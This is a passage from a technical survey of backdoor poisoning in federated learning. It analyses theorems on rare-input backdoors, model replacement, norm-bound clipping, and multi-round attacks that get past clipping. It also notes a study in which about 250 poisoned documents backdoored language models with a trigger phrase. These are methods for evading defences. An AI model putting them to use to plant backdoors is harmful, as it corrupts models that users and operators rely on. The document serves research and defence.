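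Image classifiers have no such neat division, but a similar effect is possible. For example, a model might have two input features and the weights (1, 0). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and classifies the input as an aeroplane if the total is positive and a truck if it is negative. An ordinary plane with the features (1, 0) scores 1, and an unusual plane with the features (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6. If the attacker lowers the second weight from 0 to −1, the unusual plane scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and is classified as a truck. The ordinary plane still scores 1, because its second feature is 0.

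Now suppose the target is much more like an ordinary plane, with features (0.995, 0.1). To bring its score down to −0.2 without changing the ordinary plane's score, the attacker has to lower the second weight to about −12. A target that resembles ordinary inputs requires a much larger change to the weights, and a norm bound limits the size of that change.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

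Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about multi-layer networks. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a finished model answers wrongly. Most neural networks are open to this, and no one has found a general remedy. The theorem says that if each rare input has an adversarial version that gets the attacker's answer, then some small change to the weights gives the attacker's answer for the original rare inputs, with no alteration needed. The proof changes one layer only:

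1. Call the numbers that enter the chosen layer the input's activations, written $x^{(l)}$ for layer $l$. The layer multiplies them by its weight matrix $W$. The attacker replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta$ and leaves every other layer alone.
2. For each ordinary example $x_j$, require $\Delta x_j^{(l)} = 0$. The layer's output then stays the same, so the model's answer does too.
3. For each rare example $x_i$, let $e_i$ be the difference that the adversarial alteration makes to the activations, and require $\Delta x_i^{(l)} = W e_i$. The layer's output is now what the altered input would have produced, so the later layers give the attacker's answer.
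4. Collect the activations of all the examples, ordinary and rare, as the rows of a matrix $X$. The requirements become a single equation, $\Delta X^\top = W E$. The matrix $E$ has the column $e_i$ for each rare example and a column of zeros for each ordinary one.
5. If the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which means that no example's activations are a weighted sum of the others', the equation has a solution. The smallest is $\Delta = W E (X X^\top)^{-1} X$.

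The last step is to bound the size of $\Delta$. The norm of a matrix here is the most that it can stretch a vector. The theorem assumes that no layer's weight matrix stretches anything, so $\|W\| \le 1$, and that the network uses the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and never increases the distance between two inputs. An alteration of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the input therefore changes the activations by at most $\varepsilon$. With $m$ rare examples, $\|E\|$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$. The remaining factor equals $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$, a number that approaches 0 as the rows of $X$ come closer to being linearly dependent. Altogether,

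$$\|\Delta\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

In the two-feature example, the smallest alteration that brings the unusual plane's score to −0.2 has size 0.8, and $\rho$ is about 0.63. The bound is therefore about 1.26, compared with an actual change of 1. If small alterations can fool a model (low $\varepsilon$), a small change to its weights is enough to plant the backdoor, unless $\rho$ is also small. A backdoor on four times as many rare examples at least doubles the bound, because $\sqrt{m}$ doubles and the extra rows cannot raise $\rho$.

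A lower limit follows from steps 2 and 3. Subtracting the requirement for an ordinary example from the one for a rare example gives $\Delta(x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}) = W e_i$, and so

$$\|\Delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|W e_i\|}{\|x_i^{(l)} - x_j^{(l)}\|}$$

If a target's activations are close to those of any ordinary example, the denominator is small and the change has to be large. For the plane at (0.995, 0.1), the limit is about 11.9, close to the change of 12 it needed. Wang and colleagues present this as an indirect justification for targeting rare inputs.

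### How far the theorem reaches

The assumption of linear independence requires the chosen layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples in the whole dataset, because a matrix cannot have more independent rows than columns. The image task had 50,000 ordinary photographs, plus 784 examples of Southwest planes for the attacker to train on. The last layer of that classifier takes 512 inputs, about a hundredth of the number required. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, whereas the classifier consists mostly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. The theorem therefore does not explain why the attacks in the same paper worked.

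If the ordinary examples' activations span every available direction, step 2 forces $\Delta$ to be 0 and the construction fails. A backdoor may still be possible, because the construction keeps the layer's output identical for every ordinary example, while an attacker only needs the final answers to stay the same.

The construction works even if the examples are not all independent, as long as the ordinary examples together leave some directions unused and the rare examples differ from them, and from one another, in those directions. In the two-feature example, a million more ordinary planes whose second feature is 0 would make the rows dependent, but lowering the second weight would still work on the unusual plane. Wang and colleagues do not measure whether this condition holds in the layers of real networks.

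The other assumptions matter as well:

- Two nearly identical photographs in the dataset can push $\rho$ close to 0, and the upper bound then says almost nothing.
- Trained networks do not generally keep every layer's stretch at or below 1. If five earlier layers each doubled distances, the activations could change by 32 times as much as the input did.
- The theorem covers only the listed examples. It doesn't say that a new photograph of a Southwest plane gets the false answer too, or that new ordinary inputs keep their correct ones. For that, the model has to treat similar inputs alike, as in Feldman's coupling.
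- The theorem shows that harmful weights exist, but not that training reaches them when honest clients contribute to every round.

The last limitation weakens Wang and colleagues' main conclusion, that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. This follows if a defence must ensure that no nearby setting of the weights contains a backdoor. A federated server has an easier task, since it only needs to keep the averaged model away from the settings that do.

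Wang and colleagues also argue that a backdoor on rare inputs is hard to find. They describe a function that is flat almost everywhere and differs from the correct one only in a tiny region of the input space. Gradient-based search gets no direction from a flat function, and random test inputs almost never land in the region. Their proof sketch defines the region as where the average of $n$ random inputs between 0 and 1 exceeds one half, but random inputs meet that condition half the time. A threshold of three quarters makes the argument work, because the probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about 4 in a million for 100 inputs. The argument applies to blind search, but a defender who guesses the right kind of rare input can test it.

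### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives an exact condition for when a backdoor is possible in centralised training with two classes. The attacker puts a mark on examples of one class, labels them as the other, and adds them to the training set. The learner then picks any classifier that fits all the training data. The mark does not change an example's true class, so these are artificially marked targets.

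Their measure is memorisation capacity. Let $h^*$ be the true classifier, $H$ the family of classifiers that training can choose from, and $D$ the distribution of ordinary data. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ for which the following holds. For every way of assigning a label $b_i$ to each set, some classifier $\hat h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

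A capacity of $k$ means the model can store $k$ arbitrary answers on top of a perfect solution to its real task. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's marks can produce. If it is 0, no backdoor attack of this kind can succeed. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different backdoors at the same time.

Linear classifiers are vulnerable when they have more features than the data uses. If there are $d$ features but the data varies in only $s$ independent directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if a spam filter has 10,000 features and ordinary mail varies in 9,000 directions, an attacker could plant at least 1,000 backdoors, each using a direction in which ordinary mail doesn't vary. This works the same way as lowering the second weight in the example with the two planes. If there are enough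 unused directions, the attacker doesn't need to know the data, because a mark in a random direction works with high probability.

A learner can be safe from these attacks when the data fills the space. Suppose inputs are points spread over a disc, the true classifier divides them by a straight line through the centre, and the learner can choose only among such lines. Any other line misclassifies the ordinary inputs in the two wedges between it and the true line. If the data is evenly spread, turning the line by one degree misclassifies about 0.56% of inputs. No line can give a false answer anywhere without making mistakes on ordinary data, so the capacity is 0. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions.

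Even when the inputs fill the space, a classifier that is too flexible can still memorise false labels. In another of their examples, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes $s$ times over that range, and the learner's classifiers can change label up to $d$ times. The capacity is then at least $(d - s)/2$, rounded down. If the true label changes once and the classifier can change 21 times, it can memorise false labels at ten or more separate points.

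This kind of memorisation differs from Feldman's, whose score concerns real examples that a model must store to be accurate on rare groups. Manoj and Blum measure the capacity left over once a model classifies all ordinary data correctly. In principle, a simpler model could lack that capacity and be just as accurate on ordinary data. The sets in their definition have probability 0 under the ordinary data, a case that Wang and colleagues' definition excludes. A picture of a Southwest plane falls between Feldman's theory and that of Manoj and Blum. Such planes exist, so a model needs some capacity to classify them correctly, and an attacker can use that same capacity to store a false label. Removing the capacity would harm honest users who have such pictures.

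Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested that excess capacity helps an attacker, but did not test it. Wang and colleagues later did so by attacking networks of different sizes. For the photograph task, they compared the standard classifier with a version half as wide and a wider one. The wider the network, the easier the backdoor was to plant. For the tweet classifier, they varied the number of values that represent each word, and the size of the hidden layers with it, from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 and above, and harder below that.

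The smaller models also did worse on their main tasks. This suggests that some of the capacity Wang and colleagues removed was in use, although Manoj and Blum's definition would require all of it to be spare. The result fits the long-tail theory better, since a model with less room to memorise also loses some of the rare examples it needs. The comparisons cover two tasks, and a smaller model may lose accuracy for other reasons.

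### How many poisoned examples

In Manoj and Blum's result, the number of poisoned examples sufficient for the attack depends on the flexibility of the classifier family and how reliably the attacker wants the attack to work, but not on how much clean data the learner has. A backdoor can therefore succeed even when the poisoned examples are a vanishingly small fraction of the training set.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a similar pattern in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the phrase.

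The theory only partly explains this result. It predicts that extra clean data won't dilute the attack, but also that the number of poisoned examples sufficient for an attack grows with the flexibility of the classifier family, and larger language models are more flexible. The stable figure of 250 may mean that the theoretical number is far higher than an attacker needs. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, so the experiment does not show that 250 examples would be enough to plant a more complicated one.

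The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not carry over directly to federated learning. In centralised training, the model trains directly on the poisoned documents along with the rest. In federated averaging, a client can train on 250 of them, but the server then averages its update with those of many honest clients.

### Adversarial training as a detector

Manoj and Blum also show how a learner could detect a poisoned training set. Adversarial training normally protects a model against small changes to its inputs. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the most harmful permitted change and trains the model to answer correctly despite it.

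Suppose the permitted alterations include the attacker's mark. An unmarked cat labelled "cat" then requires the model to answer "cat" for the same picture with the mark. A poisoned example, which is a marked cat labelled "dog", requires it to answer "dog". No classifier can meet both requirements for many such pictures, so enough poisoned examples keep the training error high, and the learner can reject the dataset. If the training error is low, the learner has a classifier that resists every permitted alteration, including the attacker's mark.

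Suppose a linear classifier must keep every training example at least 1 unit from the boundary between the classes, and the mark moves an input by only 0.5. An original and its marked copy with the opposite label would then have to be at least 2 units apart, on opposite sides of the boundary. They are only 0.5 apart, so no such boundary exists.

The general result assumes that the learner knows which alterations the attacker might use and that those alterations do not change an input's true class. The learner also needs enough data and a way to find the classifier with the lowest error under the worst alteration, which may be computationally infeasible. Manoj and Blum tested the method on handwritten digits with small alterations. The training error under adversarial training rose with the fraction of poisoned examples, as the theorem predicts. When that error was low, the classifier also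 resisted the marks on new digits.

Detection by adversarial training relies on a contradiction between a poisoned example and an honest one close to it. A photograph of a Southwest plane mislabelled as a truck has no near-copy in the honest data, so its false label contradicts no honest example. Adversarial training would fit the plane and small alterations of it as trucks, with low error. The detector therefore suits artificially marked targets but misses tail targets, which need no mark.

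Federated learning adds another obstacle. The learner in the theorem can measure the error on the whole training set, but a federated server would have to rely on its clients' reports, and a malicious client can report any figure. Manoj and Blum prove that learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to filtering enough poisoned examples out of the training set, so a method for one gives a method for the other. A federated server never receives the training examples, so it cannot filter them and can only act on the clients' updates.

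## What a limit on update size prevents

A server can easily limit the length of an update, and the first strong backdoor attack on federated learning depended on very long updates. In this attack, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues called model replacement, a single client trains a backdoored copy of the model, then multiplies its update by a factor large enough that the backdoored copy replaces the shared model after averaging.

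### Replacing the model

Suppose 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker starts from the current weights $w$ and trains on ordinary examples mixed with mislabelled targets. The result is a model $x$ that handles ordinary inputs well and contains the backdoor. If the attacker sends the plain update $x - w$, the server divides it by 30, and the model moves only a thirtieth of the way towards $x$. The attacker therefore sends $30(x - w)$:

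$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \frac{1}{30}\Big[30(x - w) + \sum_{i=2}^{30}(w_i - w)\Big] = x + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=2}^{30}(w_i - w)$$

The multiplication cancels the division, which leaves $x$ plus a thirtieth of the sum of the honest updates. Once the model has nearly finished training, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel, so the next model is almost exactly $x$.

Suppose a weight is 2.00 and the attacker wants it to be 2.30. An update of 0.30, averaged with 29 honest updates, would move it only to about 2.01. If the attacker multiplies the update by 30 to get 9.00, and the honest updates add up to 0.06, the weight ends at 2.00 + 9.06/30 = 2.302.

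The attacker multiplies its update by the inverse of the weight the server gives it, so the factor need not equal the number of clients in the round. Under Wang and colleagues' formula for clients with unequal data, an attacker with a tenth of the round's examples multiplies its update by 10. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task, ten clients took part in each round, but the server added only a tenth of their average to the model. Each update had a weight of one hundredth, so the factor was 100.

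Honest clients' updates cancel each other out only late in training. In the early rounds all clients learn the same common patterns, so their updates add up and overwrite the backdoor. In the word-prediction task, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted close to convergence tended to last.

Model replacement did not affect main-task accuracy, and data poisoning by a single client failed to plant a backdoor in one round. When the attacks ran over 100 rounds of the image task, model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

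### How a bound caps the attacker's share

Suppose the distance from $w$ to $x$ is 1, so the multiplied update has length 30. If the server clips every update to length 3, the attacker's update after division by 30 moves the model by 0.1, a tenth of the way to $x$. An honest client with an update of length 2 moves the model by about 0.07. Clipping therefore reduces the attacker's influence from 15 times that client's to 1.5 times.

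An attacker who knows the bound can keep the server from shrinking the update by searching for a backdoored model no more than 0.1 away from the current one and multiplying the change by 30, which keeps the update within the permitted length. The bound then works only if no such model exists within that distance, or if honest training undoes each step before the attacker can repeat it. Both are plausible for common targets, because backdooring them requires large changes to the weights and honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of them. According to *MARS* (2025), which proposes a newer defence, norm limits in general depend on the best weights for the backdoor being far from the best weights for the main task.

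Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping against their own attack, using the word-prediction task with 1,000 clients in a round. The server both clipped the updates and added noise, as in differentially private training. For five of the ten target sentences, the backdoored model lay outside a clipping bound of 15. But the attack still worked for other sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 clients, and the bounds and noise levels that stopped it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

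The same paper shows that common phrases need longer updates than rare ones. Teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. When the much rarer word "tastes" replaced "is", the length fell to 26.7.

### The 2019 test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2019. They used EMNIST, a dataset of digits written by 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each, and treated each writer as a client. In each round, 30 clients trained a small convolutional network. The attacker wanted the model to classify the 7s of 30 chosen writers, about 300 images, as 1s.

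The experiments compromised either 3.3% of clients, so that one compromised client took part in each round on average, or 0.33%, so that one took part every ten rounds. Without a limit on update size, the attack's success depended mainly on the fraction of clients compromised, and it declined when the attacker controlled less than 1% of them.

Sun and colleagues tested limits of 3, 5 and 10 on the norm of each update, against an attacker who took part in every round, knew the limit and trained within it. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. The three limits let the attacker move the model by about 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 stopped it with almost no effect on main-task accuracy.

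Combining the bound of 5 with a little random noise on each weight weakened the backdoor further, again with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise is unclear, because the text gives 0.025 as the variance and the figure gives it as the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the noise is about six times larger than if it is the standard deviation.

Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping and weak noise mitigate backdoors without hurting overall performance. They limited the claim to the attacks known at the time and noted that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better under a bound. They gave no rule for choosing the bound or the amount of noise. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of target, ordinary 7s.

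### Common targets on two datasets

In the 2023 version of their paper, Lycklama and colleagues tested the same defence more widely, on digits from the same 3,383 writers and on a second task with photographs. The attacker controlled one client in each attacked round, and both models were already fairly accurate when the attacks began. The targets were prototypical.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
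| Clients in total, and per round | 3,383 and 30 | 100 and 40 |
| Network, and its accuracy at the start | LeNet5, 88% | ResNet-20, 80% |
| Backdoor | 7s of 30 writers read as 1s | Green cars classified as birds |
| Attacker's scaling factor | 30 | 100 |
| Bound that stopped the single-shot attack | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound that stopped the continuous attack | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Bound that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
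| Bound that was too tight | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Bound set at 1.5 times the median update | 0.24 to 0.86 | 1.96 to 2.81 |

The factor for photographs is 100, although only 40 clients took part in each round, because the server weighted each update by one hundredth.

Without a bound on update size, one client planted either backdoor in a single round. An attacker who took part in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on digits and above 80% on photographs. The bounds in the table prevented these attacks with hardly any loss of main-task accuracy. On digits, stopping the attacker who took part in every round required a tighter bound than stopping the single-round attack, probably because small steps in the same direction add up.

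Lycklama and colleagues tried three attacks that adapt to the bound. One trains inside the permitted distance, as in the 2019 test. Another, Neurotoxin, changes mainly the weights that honest clients rarely update, so that honest training takes longer to erase the backdoor. The third, Anticipate, simulates the coming rounds and chooses an update that should survive them. All three failed under a suitable bound, and their backdoor accuracies differed by less than ten percent. They succeeded, to different degrees, only when the bound was too loose. These results extend the 2019 conclusion to stronger attacks and a second dataset, but only for common targets, because a continuous attack on rare inputs got past the bound.

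### More compromised clients

A norm bound limits each client separately, so the attacker's total influence grows with the number of compromised clients. With a bound of 0.6 and 30 clients in a round, two compromised clients can together move the model by up to 0.04, and eight can move it by up to 0.16.

When updates were limited to 1.5 times the median size, backdoor accuracy on digits stayed close to zero with up to two compromised clients among the 30 in each round and passed 50% with eight. Under the same limit, backdoor accuracy on photographs stayed low with up to two compromised clients among 40 and passed 50% with 20.

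In these tests, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning. The limit on update size therefore removes much of the advantage an attacker gains from manipulating updates directly.

An attacker with more information may need fewer clients. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by how far the malicious updates lie, on average, from the honest ones. They class norm bounding as a defence against large deviations, and argue that any such defence must let small enough deviations through, or the model could not learn from honest clients either. Their attacker knows the server's defence and all its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. With at most four malicious clients out of 20, such attackers broke 13 existing defences that either belong to a single type or combine types without following the paper's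 rules.

Fenaux and colleagues chose this attacker as a worst case, reasoning that a defence that withstands it will withstand weaker ones. Secure aggregation would hide the honest updates from a real attacker, and one client in 20 is a larger share than the one in 30 or 40 in the earlier tests. Their result shows that a norm bound is not guaranteed to stop every attacker, but it does not overturn the finding that a well-chosen bound stops the weaker attacks on common targets. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite that lists clipping among robust aggregation defences, also reports that none of these defences reliably stops attackers who optimise their triggers.

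### Choosing the bound

If the bound is too loose, the attacker can still scale up malicious updates, and if it is too tight, training slows because honest clients have to shrink their updates a lot. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a good bound is close to the length of honest updates, but that length depends on the network, the clients' data and the training settings. They used a bound of 1.0, while in a 2019 test on digits by the same writers, a bound of 3 was enough to stop a continuous attack. Clients in the 2019 test trained with a learning rate ten times higher, which may have made their updates longer.

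Honest updates tend to get smaller as the model converges. A bound that fits the early rounds therefore lets an attacker send updates larger than the honest ones in later rounds, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend resetting it based on the clients' current updates.

The server bases the bound on the median update length because one client can distort the average. If five clients report lengths of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1,000, the average is about 200 but the median is 0.5. A bound equal to the median would affect about half of all updates and slow training severely, so the server multiplies the median by a small constant. With a constant of 1.5, the bound in this example is 0.75. In the experiments, this constant stopped the attacks on common targets without slowing training.

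Dividing the resulting bounds by 1.5 gives median lengths of about 0.16 to 0.57 for digits and 1.3 to 1.9 for photographs. If the medians were similar in the runs with fixed bounds, the bounds that stopped the continuous attack were roughly two to six times the median, and those that were too loose were at least 16 times the median. This suggests a fair margin for error. The margin was narrower in the 2019 test, where a bound of 3 worked and a bound of 5 failed.

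A limit on update size stops untargeted attacks more easily than backdoor attacks. Untargeted attacks began to succeed only when the limit reached about 30 times the median update size, while backdoor attacks already had significant success at 15 times.

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot measure the lengths of updates itself, but clients can report them. Lycklama and colleagues consider this acceptable because a single length reveals little about a client's data. They also argue that the reports need no proof, since the median tolerates false values from up to half of the clients. False reports can still shift the median somewhat. If 8 of 30 clients report enormous lengths, the median falls at about the 70th percentile of the honest lengths, which loosens the bound.

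Recent defences still use the median, in several ways:

- In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly compute the median without revealing any client's length, and an update fails the check if it is longer than a set multiple of the median.
- In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), the bound is the median itself, and the system shrinks any longer update to the length of the shortest one in the round. If the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the last two both become 1. This punishes an attacker who sends a long update, but it punishes an honest client with unusual data just as much.
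- In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), the server first filters out suspicious updates by other criteria, then clips the rest to their median length, because the filter cannot detect updates that are merely too long.

### Checking the bound on encrypted updates

To prove that its masked update is within the bound, a client in the system of Lycklama and colleagues sends a commitment to every entry of the update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later, and the server can add commitments together without opening them. For an $L_2$ bound $M$, the client also commits to the square of each entry and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the squares add up to less than $M^2$. The client must also prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. If it wrapped at 100, an entry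 of 10 would have the square 100, which would count as 0. For an update with 262,000 weights, the proofs took 157 seconds on a powerful machine and 514 seconds on a weak one, and the client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients instead commit to their update rescaled to a standard length and, separately, to its original length, and can prove that the rescaled update has about the standard length. These proofs concern only the size of the numbers, so a client that trains on mislabelled pictures and stays within the bound passes the check.

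## How backdoors on rare inputs get past the limit

A norm bound limits how far one client can move the model in one round, but not what the update trains the model to do. The bound applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part many times can push the model in the same direction every time. The pushes add up to the extent that honest clients' training does not undo each one before the next. Honest clients seldom hold rare inputs, so when a backdoor uses such inputs, most of each push stays in the model.

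### Small steps that add up

The two-feature aircraft classifier illustrates this process. It has the weights (1, 0) and outputs "aeroplane" when the weighted sum is positive. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies. An ordinary plane has the features (1, 0), so training on it never changes the second weight.

Suppose an attacker is one of 30 clients with equal amounts of data, and the server clips updates to length 1. The attacker sends (0, −1) in every round, which is within the bound, and averaging lowers the second weight by 1/30 each time. The model classifies the unusual plane with the features (0.6, 0.8) as a truck once the second weight is below −0.75, which takes 23 rounds. The honest clients' training on ordinary planes does not counteract this change.

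The attacker has to get the second weight below −9.95 to make the model classify the more ordinary plane, with features (0.995, 0.1), as a truck. That would take 299 rounds even if no other client's updates raised the weight. Honest clients are also likely to have planes like this one, and training on them would push the weight back up.

Real training rarely leaves a weight completely alone, so some of the attacker's progress fades in any case. The toy model below adds this fading. It is an illustration and not a result from the research literature. Let $s$ be the attacker's progress, and let the backdoor start to work when $s$ reaches 1. In each round,

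$$s^{\text{next}} = (1 - r)\,s + \frac{B}{m}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the progress that honest training undoes in a round, $B$ is the norm bound and $m$ is the number of clients in the round. The attacker takes part in every round and always sends an update of length $B$. Progress stops growing when the loss in a round, $rs$, equals the gain, $B/m$. It can therefore never exceed a ceiling of $B/(mr)$. With 30 clients:

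| Fraction undone per round, $r$ | Bound, $B$ | Ceiling | Rounds until the backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (common target) | 1 | 0.07 | never |
| 0.005 (rare target) | 1 | 6.7 | 33 |
| 0.005 (rare target) | 0.5 | 3.3 | 72 |
| 0.005 (rare target) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 277 |
| 0.005 (rare target) | 0.15 | 1.0 | never |

Any bound up to 15 stops the backdoor on the common target, so a bound of 1 is more than tight enough. On the rare target, halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 only delays the backdoor. To stop it, the server has to lower the bound to 0.15, which is a hundred times tighter than the common target requires.

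The attacker can gain at most $B/m$ in a single round, or 0.033 with a bound of 1. A gain of 1 in one round would take an update of length 30. The bound therefore stops single-shot attacks on both common and rare targets, and the difference between them appears only when the attacker attacks over multiple rounds.

The toy model treats $r$ as constant, although forgetting probably changes as the trained model converges, and it assumes that the attacker's pushes all point in the same direction. It also sets the threshold for success at 1 for both kinds of target, although a common target usually needs a larger change to the weights, as the second plane did. Its numbers therefore don't predict how many rounds a real attack takes.

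### Attacks under clipping in 2020

Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on rare inputs in five tasks, each starting from a partly trained model, and tested defences on three of them.

| Task | Clients in total, and per round | Accuracy at the start | Backdoor | Bound in the clipping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 200 and 10 | 78% | Southwest planes labelled "truck" | 2 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 and 30 | 88% | 7s from Swedish church records labelled "1" | 2 |
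| Larger photographs | 1,000 and 10 | 69% | People in Cretan costume given an unrelated label | not tested |
| Tweets, positive or negative | 1,948 and 10 | 75% | Positive tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos labelled "negative" | 1.5 |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 and 10 or 100 | 19% | Sentences about Athens completed with a negative word | not tested |

(The paper gives two different numbers of Reddit clients per round.)

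In the tests of defences, one attacker took part in every tenth round. Some attackers used data poisoning, and the server clipped their updates if they were too long. Others used model poisoning and kept their model within the permitted distance of the shared one, so clipping never changed their updates.

The attackers who controlled the training got past clipping and every other defence in the study, although Wang and colleagues say that this took careful tuning. Clipping slowed the attackers who could only change their data, but they still planted the backdoor when they took part often enough. They did worse against defences that compare clients' updates with one another.

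Wang and colleagues suggest that clipping failed against data poisoning because the attacker can inject the backdoor gradually over a series of attacks, but they did not test this explanation separately.

The digit task can be roughly compared with a 2019 experiment by Sun and colleagues, which used digits by the same writers. In that experiment, a bound of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round and targeted ordinary 7s. In the 2020 experiment, a backdoor on 7s from church records got past a tighter bound of 2, even though the attacker took part only a tenth as often. The change of target is the most obvious reason, but the two experiments also differed in other training settings.

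A norm bound of 2 was arguably not very tight, since a typical honest update in the 2019 experiment was well within it. Wang and colleagues set their bounds in advance without tying them to the length of honest updates, so their results leave open whether a better-chosen bound would have worked.

They did show that the false answer spread beyond the attacker's own examples. For the plane backdoor, they measured backdoor accuracy on 196 test images that the attacker had not trained on. The model had learned something about Southwest planes in general, or at least about small photographs of them. The 196 images were 49 photographs, each in four rotations, so a single photograph could change the result by about 2 percentage points.

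### Common and rare targets under the same bound

Lycklama and colleagues answered the objection about the bound in the 2023 version of their paper. They kept the bound at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, which had stopped the attacks on common targets, and switched to rare targets. These were the church-record 7s and the Southwest planes that Wang and colleagues had collected.

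| Attack under the bound | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Common target, every round | backdoor accuracy stays below 10% | backdoor accuracy stays below 10% |
| Rare target, one round only | fails | fails |
| Rare target, every round | reaches 50% after about 75 rounds | reaches 50% after about 500 rounds |

This is better evidence for accumulation than the 2020 results. With the bound held fixed, an attack on a given target fails in one round but succeeds over many, and a given attacker succeeds on rare inputs but not on common ones. The toy model has the same pattern.

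On digits, the bound varied between 0.24 and 0.86 during training, and the server divided each update by 30, so the attacker could move the model by at most about 0.03 per round, or about 2 over 75 rounds. On photographs, the bound was between 1.96 and 2.81 and the server divided each update by 100, which also allowed at most about 0.03 per round, but up to 14 over 500 rounds. Since the maximum steps were about the same size, the photograph backdoor either needed a larger total change to the weights or had more of its progress undone during training. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

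The round counts are also approximate because Lycklama and colleagues plotted accuracy as a moving average over 20 rounds, so the backdoor may have reached 50% somewhat earlier than 75 or 500 rounds.

They also ran the continuous attack on images of random noise. Under the same bound, the model learned the attacker's label for the noise almost perfectly in less than 100 rounds. Noise has no natural oddity for the model to pick up on, so this supports the view that the attack relies on the absence of honest data near the target. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, found its construction of rare sets loosely defined and asked whether essentially any data from outside the digit dataset would have a similarly low density. The noise result suggests that the distinction between a rare 7 and meaningless noise hardly matters to an attacker,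 though it matters more to the people whose 7s get misread.

Controlling the training procedure gave the attacker only a moderate advantage on rare targets. Data poisoning reached at least half the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on the rare 7s and planes, and about the same accuracy on noise. An attacker can therefore succeed with only mislabelled examples, and even proof that the client ran the prescribed training program would not expose the attack.

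Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound cannot prevent continuous attacks on tail targets. Their experiments cover only two datasets, with one naturally rare target in each, and an attacker who is present in every round, so they support a narrower claim. It is hard for an attacker to take part in every round of a system with very many clients, and Lycklama and colleagues see this as a reason to use norm bounds anyway. A bound below 1.5 times the median might also have stopped the attack on rare targets, though it would have made training somewhat worse.

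### When honest clients hold the same rare data

If the attack works because no one contradicts the false label, honest clients with correctly labelled examples should weaken it. They did in tests by Wang and colleagues, but the backdoor was still relatively strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples.

The reviewer who questioned the rare sets in the paper by Wang and colleagues was also surprised by this result. The reviewer expected a much lower backdoor accuracy with as many correct labels as false ones, and asked whether the correctly and falsely labelled examples were distributed differently among the clients.

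The details of the Reddit task suggest that they were. The attacker's data contained the false sentence 100 times, and the attacker took part in every tenth round. In the run with a 50% honest share, the researchers scattered 40,000 copies of the correct sentence at random among the 80,000 clients, so each client held half a copy on average. The ten clients in each round therefore held about 5 correct copies in total. Over ten rounds, the model was trained on about 50 correct copies and 100 false ones. In the run with a 90% share, there were 72,000 correct copies, or about 90 every ten rounds, still slightly fewer than the false ones.

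In this task, the percentages describe how many clients could contradict the attacker, not how often they did. The correct version was far more common than the attacker's in the whole population but less common in the actual training. Counting copies is only a rough guide to influence, since 100 copies concentrated in one attacker's update may have more or less effect than honest clients' copies spread over many. But it does explain why an honest share of 50% need not cancel the attack.

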